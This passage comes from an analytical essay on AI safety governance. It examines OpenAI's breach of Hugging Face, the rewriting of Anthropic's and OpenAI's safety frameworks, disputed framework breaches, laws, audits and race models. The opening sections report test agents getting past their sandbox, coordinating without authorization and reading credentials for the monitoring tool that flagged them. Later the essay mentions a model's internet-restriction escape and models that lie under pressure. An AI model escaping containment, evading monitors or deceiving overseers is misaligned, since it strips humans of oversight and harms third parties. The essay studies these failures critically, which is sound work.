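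At OpenAI, the shared condition was probably the belief that the test environment was sealed, rather than a rush. That belief made it seem safe to reduce the models' safeguards and leave the reasoning monitors off. It may also have made the alert of 27 June look like part of the exercise. If so, one false assumption would have weakened prevention, detection and the human response. It would be both Turner's normal starting point and the common cause in the arithmetic.

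The agents also reached some of the defences. They read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alerts. OpenAI rightly concluded in its report that prevention, detection and mitigation each need overlapping controls that do not depend on one another. But the controls it lists there are mostly technical, and two separate firewalls give little protection if one tired person can approve an exception to both.

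### Robinson's criticism

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" (The Atlantic, October 2026). He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*).

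He criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that staff work in "perpetual sprints". He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's error cannot cause a catastrophe. He also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or a reactor from melting down, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

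An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". That is true of the August pause, but it came after both the incident and the discovery of a new model's hacking ability. The reply does not answer Robinson's complaint that the company learns from failures after they happen. It also does not address his remark about expertise, which OpenAI could rebut by naming people it has hired from aviation or nuclear power.

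Robinson saw the company's launches firsthand, and his account of constant hurry agrees with what GPT-4o's testers told the Washington Post two years earlier. But launch pressure does not by itself explain the July breach. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, and nobody has published evidence that a deadline influenced the decisions of 27 June or 7 July. Haste may have contributed indirectly, since busy people pass on less information and ask fewer questions.

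Robinson's proposal for redundancy also depends on the company not rushing every release. If every release is rushed, one dangerous model in six in the example would get past all three layers, and more layers staffed by the same exhausted people would add little. Nuclear plants have redundancy, but they also operate under licences, and a regulator can keep a plant shut until the operator has explained a fault. Robinson seems to accept that redundancy isn't enough, since the Chinese summary reports his conclusion that the pressure for safety has to come from outside the company.

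### OpenAI's response

OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused because of both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its framework. So the pause doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded to the incident alone. The company did accept delays to its research, and it moved staff to security and alignment work.

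The conditions for restarting are more useful than the pause itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that many projects involving Astra or hacking would stay on hold until they met a tougher security standard. Earlier, on 7 July, the tests had resumed once the shared service was working again. A fixed standard makes it harder for a team to restart work just because the visible damage is gone.

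OpenAI now requires software to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools. (Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful answers.) OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because the company improved its monitors using lessons from the same incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if OpenAI had responded better than it did on 27 June.

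Under the new 30-minute rule, responders who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when somebody in effect needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI also plans written triggers for escalation, covering attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. These triggers would have applied in both May and June.

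The changes had an early test on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on internet access. The monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model. A person stopped the run two and a half hours later, according to 华尔街见闻's summary of Robinson's essay. This was a great improvement on July, when agents were loose for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them, but it was five times the 30 minutes in the new rule. The rule may not have applied, since it covers only the most severe alerts. The 30 minutes also run from when responders are called, and the summary gives neither the alert's severity nor the time of that call.

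The alarm apparently worked, but the decision that followed was delayed. OpenAI had said in August that it was working on software to end tests automatically if nobody answered an alert. This would remove the reliance on a person to respond, which was the weakest point in both incidents, but it would also stop some harmless runs. OpenAI paused training on its latest models again after the September incident.

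That burden depends on the number of false alarms. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, ranging from attempts to get around safeguards to attempts to evade monitoring. Spending half an hour on each of 20,000 incidents would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's working time. Most would not count as severe, but somebody has to identify the ones that do. If nearly all the severe alerts are false, responders will learn to expect that, and the 30 minutes will become a formality. OpenAI could guard against this by occasionally staging a real escape from a sealed environment, without warning the responders, and timing them.

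Written triggers also depend on people being willing to report what they see. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure which contacts with outside experts are still allowed. They deny being the source of a leak to the press. They have an obvious interest in this account, and outsiders cannot yet judge why OpenAI dismissed them. But the fear could do harm whether or not the dismissals were fair. The team that saw the first signs in May needed to report them, and a team in the same position now might be more hesitant about whom to tell.

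Outsiders had little power to step in before the breach. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that these duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. The model that did most of the damage was never on sale. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Such a law would have helped his company only after the attack.

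Fifteen US states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general has sent it a subpoena. Those investigators may be able to obtain the messages that staff wrote in late May, on 27 June and before the restart on 7 July, which METR and Redwood were not asked to examine.

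## Companies that rewrite their own safety rules

OpenAI wrote its new rules on alerts itself and can change them again. Any AI developer that writes its own safety framework can do the same. The invented company's framework requires filters once a model breaks into ten of forty practice networks, and its new model breaks into twenty-four. Releasing the model without filters would be a violation, but if the company raised the threshold to thirty the day before launch, it could release the same model to the same people without filters and break no rule.

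A company can have good reasons to change a safety rule. Reason traced many violations to rules that specify too much, and HSE advises managers to drop rules that serve no purpose. But when British Rail's shunters found a rule unworkable, they could only break it, whereas an AI company can delete the rule and earn money by doing so. Outsiders therefore need a way to tell whether a company changed a rule to fix it or to avoid following it.

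### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would have certain safeguards in place or stop. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the policy as the strongest commitment any leading developer had made. It was the first framework of its kind, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to these documents.

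Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, set out what the company would do if a model needed stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, called ASL-3, that the company could not provide at once. It would first try quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those measures failed, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If the problem was security, it would delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also compare any new model in training with the one it could not protect, and pause the training if the new model became as capable.

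The promise was narrower than many people believed. Only a failure of security could stop training, because Anthropic did not count weak safeguards on its products as a reason to stop. It expected to rarely need the strongest measures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could propose changes. The board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. Beyond that, Anthropic only had to publish the new version before it took effect. Anthropic followed this procedure when it dropped the promise in 2026.

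### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 24 February, separates what Anthropic recommends for every developer from what it commits to do regardless of what others do. The recommendations are demanding. For example, a developer whose models could do the work of large, top-level research teams should make a strong argument that not even a powerful state could use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic writes of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

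Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. One is when it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker.

Otherwise, Anthropic now promises mainly to plan and report. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it will grade itself on but describes as "not hard commitments". Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and any internal-only models that add significant risk. If the report relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must explicitly approve it, and Anthropic must explain what it has done to seek regulation. Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that could produce two years of AI progress in one year and if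 the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need.

Under the old policy, training a stronger model without the required security would have been a violation. Now, outside the two remaining cases, this is allowed as long as Anthropic reports the risk and gives its reasons. Anthropic could still violate the policy in other ways, such as by not publishing a report.

Anthropic said the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful developers went ahead, had not yet arisen. So it was avoiding a possible future violation, with no sign that it was covering up an existing one. Changing the rule early was more honest than changing it the night before a launch, but Anthropic also withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether the company would keep it.

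### Kaplan's and Karnofsky's reasons

According to Gallagher, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the change by telling TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the design. The next level of safeguards would have had to withstand state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well need that level within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models posed little risk of helping to make weapons. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling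 evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused during such a long period of doubt might seem to have raised a false alarm.

Karnofsky's most important argument is that once crossing a threshold meant a ruinous pause, staff were under enormous pressure to find that no model had crossed it. He says he felt this pressure, but he does not think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. If he is right, a strict rule can replace a visible violation with a hidden error, because a company that will not pause has a motive to run a weak test or read the result generously. Similarly, a bonus for having few accidents can lead workers to stop reporting them.

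This is a good reason to change something, but it doesn't mean Anthropic had to drop the pause. The company could have kept it and had someone outside do the measurement. The rewrite also leaves much of the pressure in place, since a finding that a model is dangerous can still hurt sales and reputation. Karnofsky would probably reply that an outside judge could have forced a pause that he thinks would have done no good. Better testing cannot settle whether it helps for one company to pause alone.

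He has better evidence for his view that goals work when they are difficult but achievable. Anthropic's models became much harder to talk into helping with weapons, and he thinks this happened because the policy made it a goal for the whole company, including departments with other priorities. The roadmap is meant to repeat that success, but the threat behind its goals is weaker, because missing one leads to embarrassment rather than a halt to training.

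Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. GovAI still concluded that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not keep, but added that the effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted. I would add that honesty in February 2026 does not undo people's earlier reliance on the promise.

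### Telling learning from drift

Barkett and colleagues would check how the wording of a company's safety rules changes, and whether the revisions follow safety findings or competitors' moves. If the company is learning, they expect its thresholds to become more precise or stricter. If it is normalizing deviance, they expect it to write more permissive rules and entrench its provisions for adjusting to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough dated revisions to try this.

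| Revision | Stricter | Looser | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Full tests up to six months apart instead of three | A review that found late and weak tests |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | No event named |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Separate reports on safeguards | Persuasion no longer a tracked danger | More frequent model updates |
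| Anthropic, May 2025 | Nothing | Security standard excludes more insiders | The standard was about to apply |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, including on some internal models | No general promise to pause | Growing difficulty in ruling out a threshold; competition |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Trust can request outside review and must approve the reviewers | Nothing | No event named |
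| Anthropic, July 2026 | Must disclose that it has redacted a report | Fewer staff see the full report | Growth of the company |

The October 2024 revision looks most like learning. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It said that the extra days had improved the tests and that a three-month deadline forced its teams to hurry. The revision doubled the interval to six months, which follows Reason's advice to make rules workable but also relaxed a deadline the company had missed by only three days.

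The February 2026 revision fits drift better, because Anthropic cited other developers' behaviour as its reason for dropping the pause. The provision about competitors also moved from a footnote in 2025 to the introduction and an appendix in 2026, as Barkett and colleagues would expect under normalization. Yet the same revision extended the reports to some internal models. Since then, all the clear tightening has concerned disclosure and review, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, loosened part of that too. It requires that at least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, where previously all staff with regular clearance did. Anthropic had earlier presented that wider readership as a check on misleading redactions.

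Timing alone is weak evidence that a competitor's release prompted a company to revise its safety rules, because competitors release models so often. If competitors' major releases come at random, about once a month on average, the chance that at least one falls in the 30 days before a given revision is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 per cent. At two a month it is 86 per cent. Most revisions would therefore come soon after a competitor's release, whatever caused them.

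The test also leaves out a third possibility, that a company revises a rule because following it is about to become difficult. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with continuing access to a model's weights, from the threats its ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. It justified the change on safety grounds, saying that the main danger was many users getting past the filters and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Barkett and colleagues' test would count this as learning. But Karnofsky has since said that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be sincere, but only the first appeared in the log.

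People often discover a rule's faults when it first applies, so a revision at that moment can still be justified. A more revealing check would be to apply the old and new versions to the same model and see what the company no longer has to do. The invented company no longer has to build filters. An outsider can do this check without guessing at motives, provided the company has published both versions and the model's test results.

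### OpenAI's two rewrites

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the framework's levels of danger to two. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and said it would handle that risk through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. It also added research categories for dangers it wanted to study but could not yet measure well. A new clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

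In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again. The Free Press Journal reported that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had mostly set in 2023. The Hugging Face breach and Astra's possibly Critical hacking ability, which had led to the August pause, also prompted the wider changes, including safeguards earlier in development. By Barkett and colleagues' test, this is the best case of learning in either company's history, because the revision followed new information about danger and, by OpenAI's description, made its practices stricter.

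The written rules will be the best evidence of whether OpenAI has learned from the summer. Its most demanding requirement is that models at the Critical level have safeguards during development, and Astra is the first model to trigger it. If the new framework keeps that requirement and defines it more precisely, OpenAI has learned. If it raises the threshold so that a model like Astra would fall below it, OpenAI will have done what the invented company did.

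### Three disputed breaches

Companies can also keep a rule and dispute what it means. Gallagher describes three such cases from 2025 and 2026.

In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from releasing a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do. If the framework made no exception for coding models, this was a violation, and the clearest of the three because the limit was a number. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance could move a score by about three points either way, so that result barely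 distinguishes a model that passes from one that fails.

Whether Google followed its own framework depends on facts that outsiders cannot see. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

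Google's first reply doesn't answer the charge, because the rule depends on performance, not on the underlying model. The second reply would answer it if the evaluations took place before 12 February and covered the dangers in the framework. A dated test log would quickly settle both questions.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classed the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's safety rules therefore required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims of its own. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this standard. It called the wording of the rules ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found the wording clear.

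OpenAI reads its rule as requiring the safeguards only for models capable of long-range autonomy. But it says it has no robust way to test for that ability, which its 2025 framework listed among the dangers it could not yet measure well. If nobody can show that a model has the ability, the rule may never take effect. OpenAI's staff clearly noticed the problem before release, so this was not a slip or lapse. OpenAI either misread its rule or chose a convenient reading, and nobody outside the company had the authority to decide which before the model went on sale.

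### What the laws punish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the law had covered xAI's framework in August 2025, the Grok case could have led to legal action as well as criticism. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and the EU's Code of Practice does so for companies that sign it.

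These laws make it riskier to break a rule but leave companies free to change it. SB 53, as California enacted it, requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The invented company could raise its threshold, release the model the next day and publish its justification three weeks later. The requirement still has some value, because it turns a quiet breach into a dated public decision that critics can examine.

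The maximum penalty, $1 million, is also small. Gallagher notes that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue, at which rate it would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. The penalty would not deter an amoral calculator, though customers and courts could care more about an official finding of a violation than about the money.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, much as jurors who punish written risk analysis may teach companies to avoid writing it. Anthropic, for example, had endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which makes more detailed promises, remains voluntary.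 Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the worst dangers and that laws define catastrophic risk differently. That is a fair reason to have two documents, but a weaker reason to make the enforceable one vaguer.

A waiting period would close part of the gap. Legislators could let a company tighten its framework immediately but require it to wait 90 days before loosening it, and the looser rules would not apply to models that had already been tested. The invented company could then still raise its threshold to thirty, but not for the model that broke into twenty-four networks. An outside body could waive the wait when a rule turned out to be harmful.

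### The case for flexible rules

Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, sees SB 53's open-endedness as arguably a strength. In Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead.

Anthropic's attempts to define a single threshold support him. In February 2026 it set a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By April it had to clarify that this meant progress in AI as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. In July it considered a harder case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays level. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". If a legislature had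 written the February wording into law, it would have needed to amend it twice in five months.

But this evidence is about how to measure a danger, and it is much less useful for deciding what should happen once a company has found one. Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but she does not think the companies should write them either. Her model is accounting, where a non-profit board of experts writes the rules for company accounts and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI, in which governments would set the outcomes they want and competing private bodies, licensed by the government, would decide how to achieve them. Such bodies could revise a threshold as quickly as Anthropic did, but would have no model to sell. They would need protection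 from the companies they supervise, because a developer able to choose its regulator would be tempted to choose a lenient one.

### Outside auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts check developers' safety claims using confidential information, including training and governance records and interviews with staff. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more and examine the whole company. The highest level would let auditors rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to reach either of the top two levels.

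Ball is one of the paper's many contributors. Not all of them endorse every claim in it, but his involvement suggests that flexible rules and strict checking are compatible.

Auditors would have helped more with some of the three disputes than with others. They could have settled the Google dispute by checking dates. They could have reported xAI's score, but someone else would have had to stop the release. Settling the OpenAI dispute would have required an auditor with authority to interpret the framework, which is a stronger power than access to records.

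It is also hard to keep auditors independent while companies choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a public body to supervise the auditors. Anthropic already excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and since April its trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer.

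Gallagher points out that an audit is only as strict as the standard it checks against. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and in 2027 a reviewer could truthfully report full compliance with a policy that no longer contains the promise to pause. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by having auditors judge companies against industry best practice as well as their own policies, although best practice may also weaken if several companies loosen their rules together. Auditors could also list every rule a company had changed since the last audit and every model it had released that the old rules would have held back.

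## Competition in which no company breaks its rules

The danger from AI can grow even when no company loosens or breaks its rules. Suppose ten developers all follow frameworks like the invented company's. Each tests its models, fits the filters its rules require and releases only what those rules allow. The risk to the public can still rise with every launch, because each framework covers only one company, not the combined risk from all ten.

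### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described how people who each act sensibly can together create the conditions for a disaster. He pictured work as taking place inside three boundaries: financial failure, unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Managers avoid financial failure by demanding efficiency, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both responses push work towards the safety boundary. A safety campaign can push the other way, but only while it continues.

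People often can't see how close they are to this boundary, because weakening one of several defences usually has no visible effect. How far one person can safely go depends on what people elsewhere have done to the other defences.

The *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its bow doors open, but Rasmussen also looked at less direct causes. Extra equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had reduced the ship's stability. A transfer to Zeebrugge had changed how it docked, and time pressure had changed how the crew worked. People in different departments made these choices at different times, mostly to save money or time, and none of them could see the whole pattern. Rasmussen thought that preventing the act that triggered such an accident would probably only postpone it, because some other ordinary variation in someone's work would trigger it later.

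He found that when the shipping market slumped in the 1980s, competition also weakened the insurers and national authorities that were supposed to check shipowners. AI testers who need a developer's goodwill to get access to its next model are in a similar position.

Rasmussen relied heavily on accident reports, so his account is as prone to hindsight bias as Reason's and Turner's. He also blamed competitive pressure for Chernobyl, although a Soviet power station had no competitors. Pressure to produce may therefore be enough to cause drift, and competition may only speed it up.

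He advised organizations to make the boundary visible to the people near it. He trusted this more than widening the safety margin, because people tend to use up extra margin, an effect he discussed for radar and anti-lock brakes. A numerical threshold in a safety framework makes one boundary visible, but it shows a company only its own distance from danger, not how much margin its competitors have used.

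### A race with no errors in it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Every team knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are, so none makes an error, and there are no rules to violate.

Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

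A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/µ. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when every team's safety is *s* = µ/(*en*). If that exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team would want to change its choice on its own. Below complete safety, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and with their enmity.

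Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra knowledge about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because it gives a weak team a reason to gamble and a leader with a close rival a reason to hurry. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. At *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster, while one who is 1 ahead takes every precaution.

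Reducing enmity greatly lowers the chance of disaster. For five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, halving *e* cuts that chance from 60 to 20 per cent. Having fewer teams usually lowers it too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak team wins by taking risks.

### What the race model leaves out

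The exact percentages mean little because they depend on invented quantities. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged some of the model's simplifications. Real teams differ in how much they dislike one another, are unsure how safe their systems are, and adjust to their rivals over time. The model also has one race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that safety only slows a team down. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, listed under *ai arms race*, one reader objected that developers need some safety for their AI to be useful at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Dario Amodei has described how safety can also help a company recruit. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which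 responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice only to please Anthropic. He also points out that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages everyone else to go faster.

Armstrong and colleagues found a danger in sharing information about capability. Their result is not an argument against publishing risk reports or test dates, from which rivals would learn about a company's precautions.

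A later model has two players and four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard rushes to catch up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* attributes the model to KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In this model, the harm from losing control of AI can outweigh the benefit of winning, so a player may prefer to lose the race. Both players may therefore hold back, but only if they believe in the danger.

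### Twenty acceptable releases

Real frameworks account for competitors differently. They allow a company to judge its model by its marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to a world that already contains other companies' models.

If every framework allows a release that adds up to half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe from the models already on the market, twenty releases at that limit would raise the chance by ten points. The last company can truthfully report that it added only a twentieth of the increase.

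Thiokol's engineers also compared each damaged seal with the damage they had already accepted. But their judgement drifted, whereas here every company may measure the risk correctly. The releases themselves change the standard of comparison.

Ten points is an upper limit. A criminal who can already use 19 models gains little from another much like them, so later releases may add far less than the rule allows. That is less reassuring when each new model can do something the earlier ones could not. A limit on the total added by all the models would be safer. If that limit were two points, the fifth such company would have to make its model safer or wait, and somebody would have to decide which companies got to use the allowance.

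In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that covers rivals releasing models with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could make severe harm much more likely whatever OpenAI did, which would limit what its own safeguards could achieve. The clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements in response, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the release and judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

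These conditions do prevent one kind of race. Suppose OpenAI's filters have to block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters block 80 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 85 per cent if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change, but it could not drop to 75. A rival with the same clause could not then cite OpenAI's cut to justify its own, because OpenAI's filters would still be stronger. The two therefore cannot keep undercutting each other, but the less careful developer now determines how careful the other has to be.

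OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, the evidence it considers includes the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework does not require OpenAI to announce that rivals' models affected such a decision. Anthropic, which dropped its promise to pause partly because of competitors, is stricter on this point. Its board and trustees must approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals.

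The companies' argument is reasonable for a single release. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict filters annoy honest users and stop few criminals. But all the companies can make this argument at once, just as they can all claim that rivals would take their place.

### Ten careful developers and one mistake

Competition also makes it more likely that somebody will misjudge a model. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is about groups in which any member can act alone and affect everyone. In 1859 many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one to do it. Thomas Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

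If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose ten developers each have an equally dangerous model and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. This holds even if all ten care only about the public good and none is especially careless, because the most optimistic developer can release a model without the others' agreement.

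The calculation assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. Developers that share a testing supplier, as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI shared Irregular, are more likely to be wrong at the same time. If all ten developers made identical errors, the chance of any dangerous release would fall to 5 per cent, but whenever one released a dangerous model, all ten would.

Independence also makes a second opinion valuable. Suppose each release also needed approval from an outside reviewer who had the same 5 per cent error rate and whose errors were independent of the developer's. Both would be wrong 0.25 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one dangerous release among the ten would fall to about 2.5 per cent. Halving each developer's own error rate instead would reduce that chance only to 22 per cent.

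Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone by sharing their evidence, demanding a higher expected benefit before acting, or following a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They kept to the moratorium until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in 1975.

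A vote among AI developers would be less convincing. Bostrom and colleagues noted that people who think an initiative is harmful may never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who can act may favour action. Anyone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to run a company that builds it. Most of the people at risk would also have no vote.

They also admitted that history poses a problem for their principle, since lone dissenters have often turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War that most of his colleagues would presumably have kept hidden. The critique *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. The objection is weaker for releasing AI models, because a company that wrongly delays a safe model can release it later but may be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous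 one.

### The calls to slow down together

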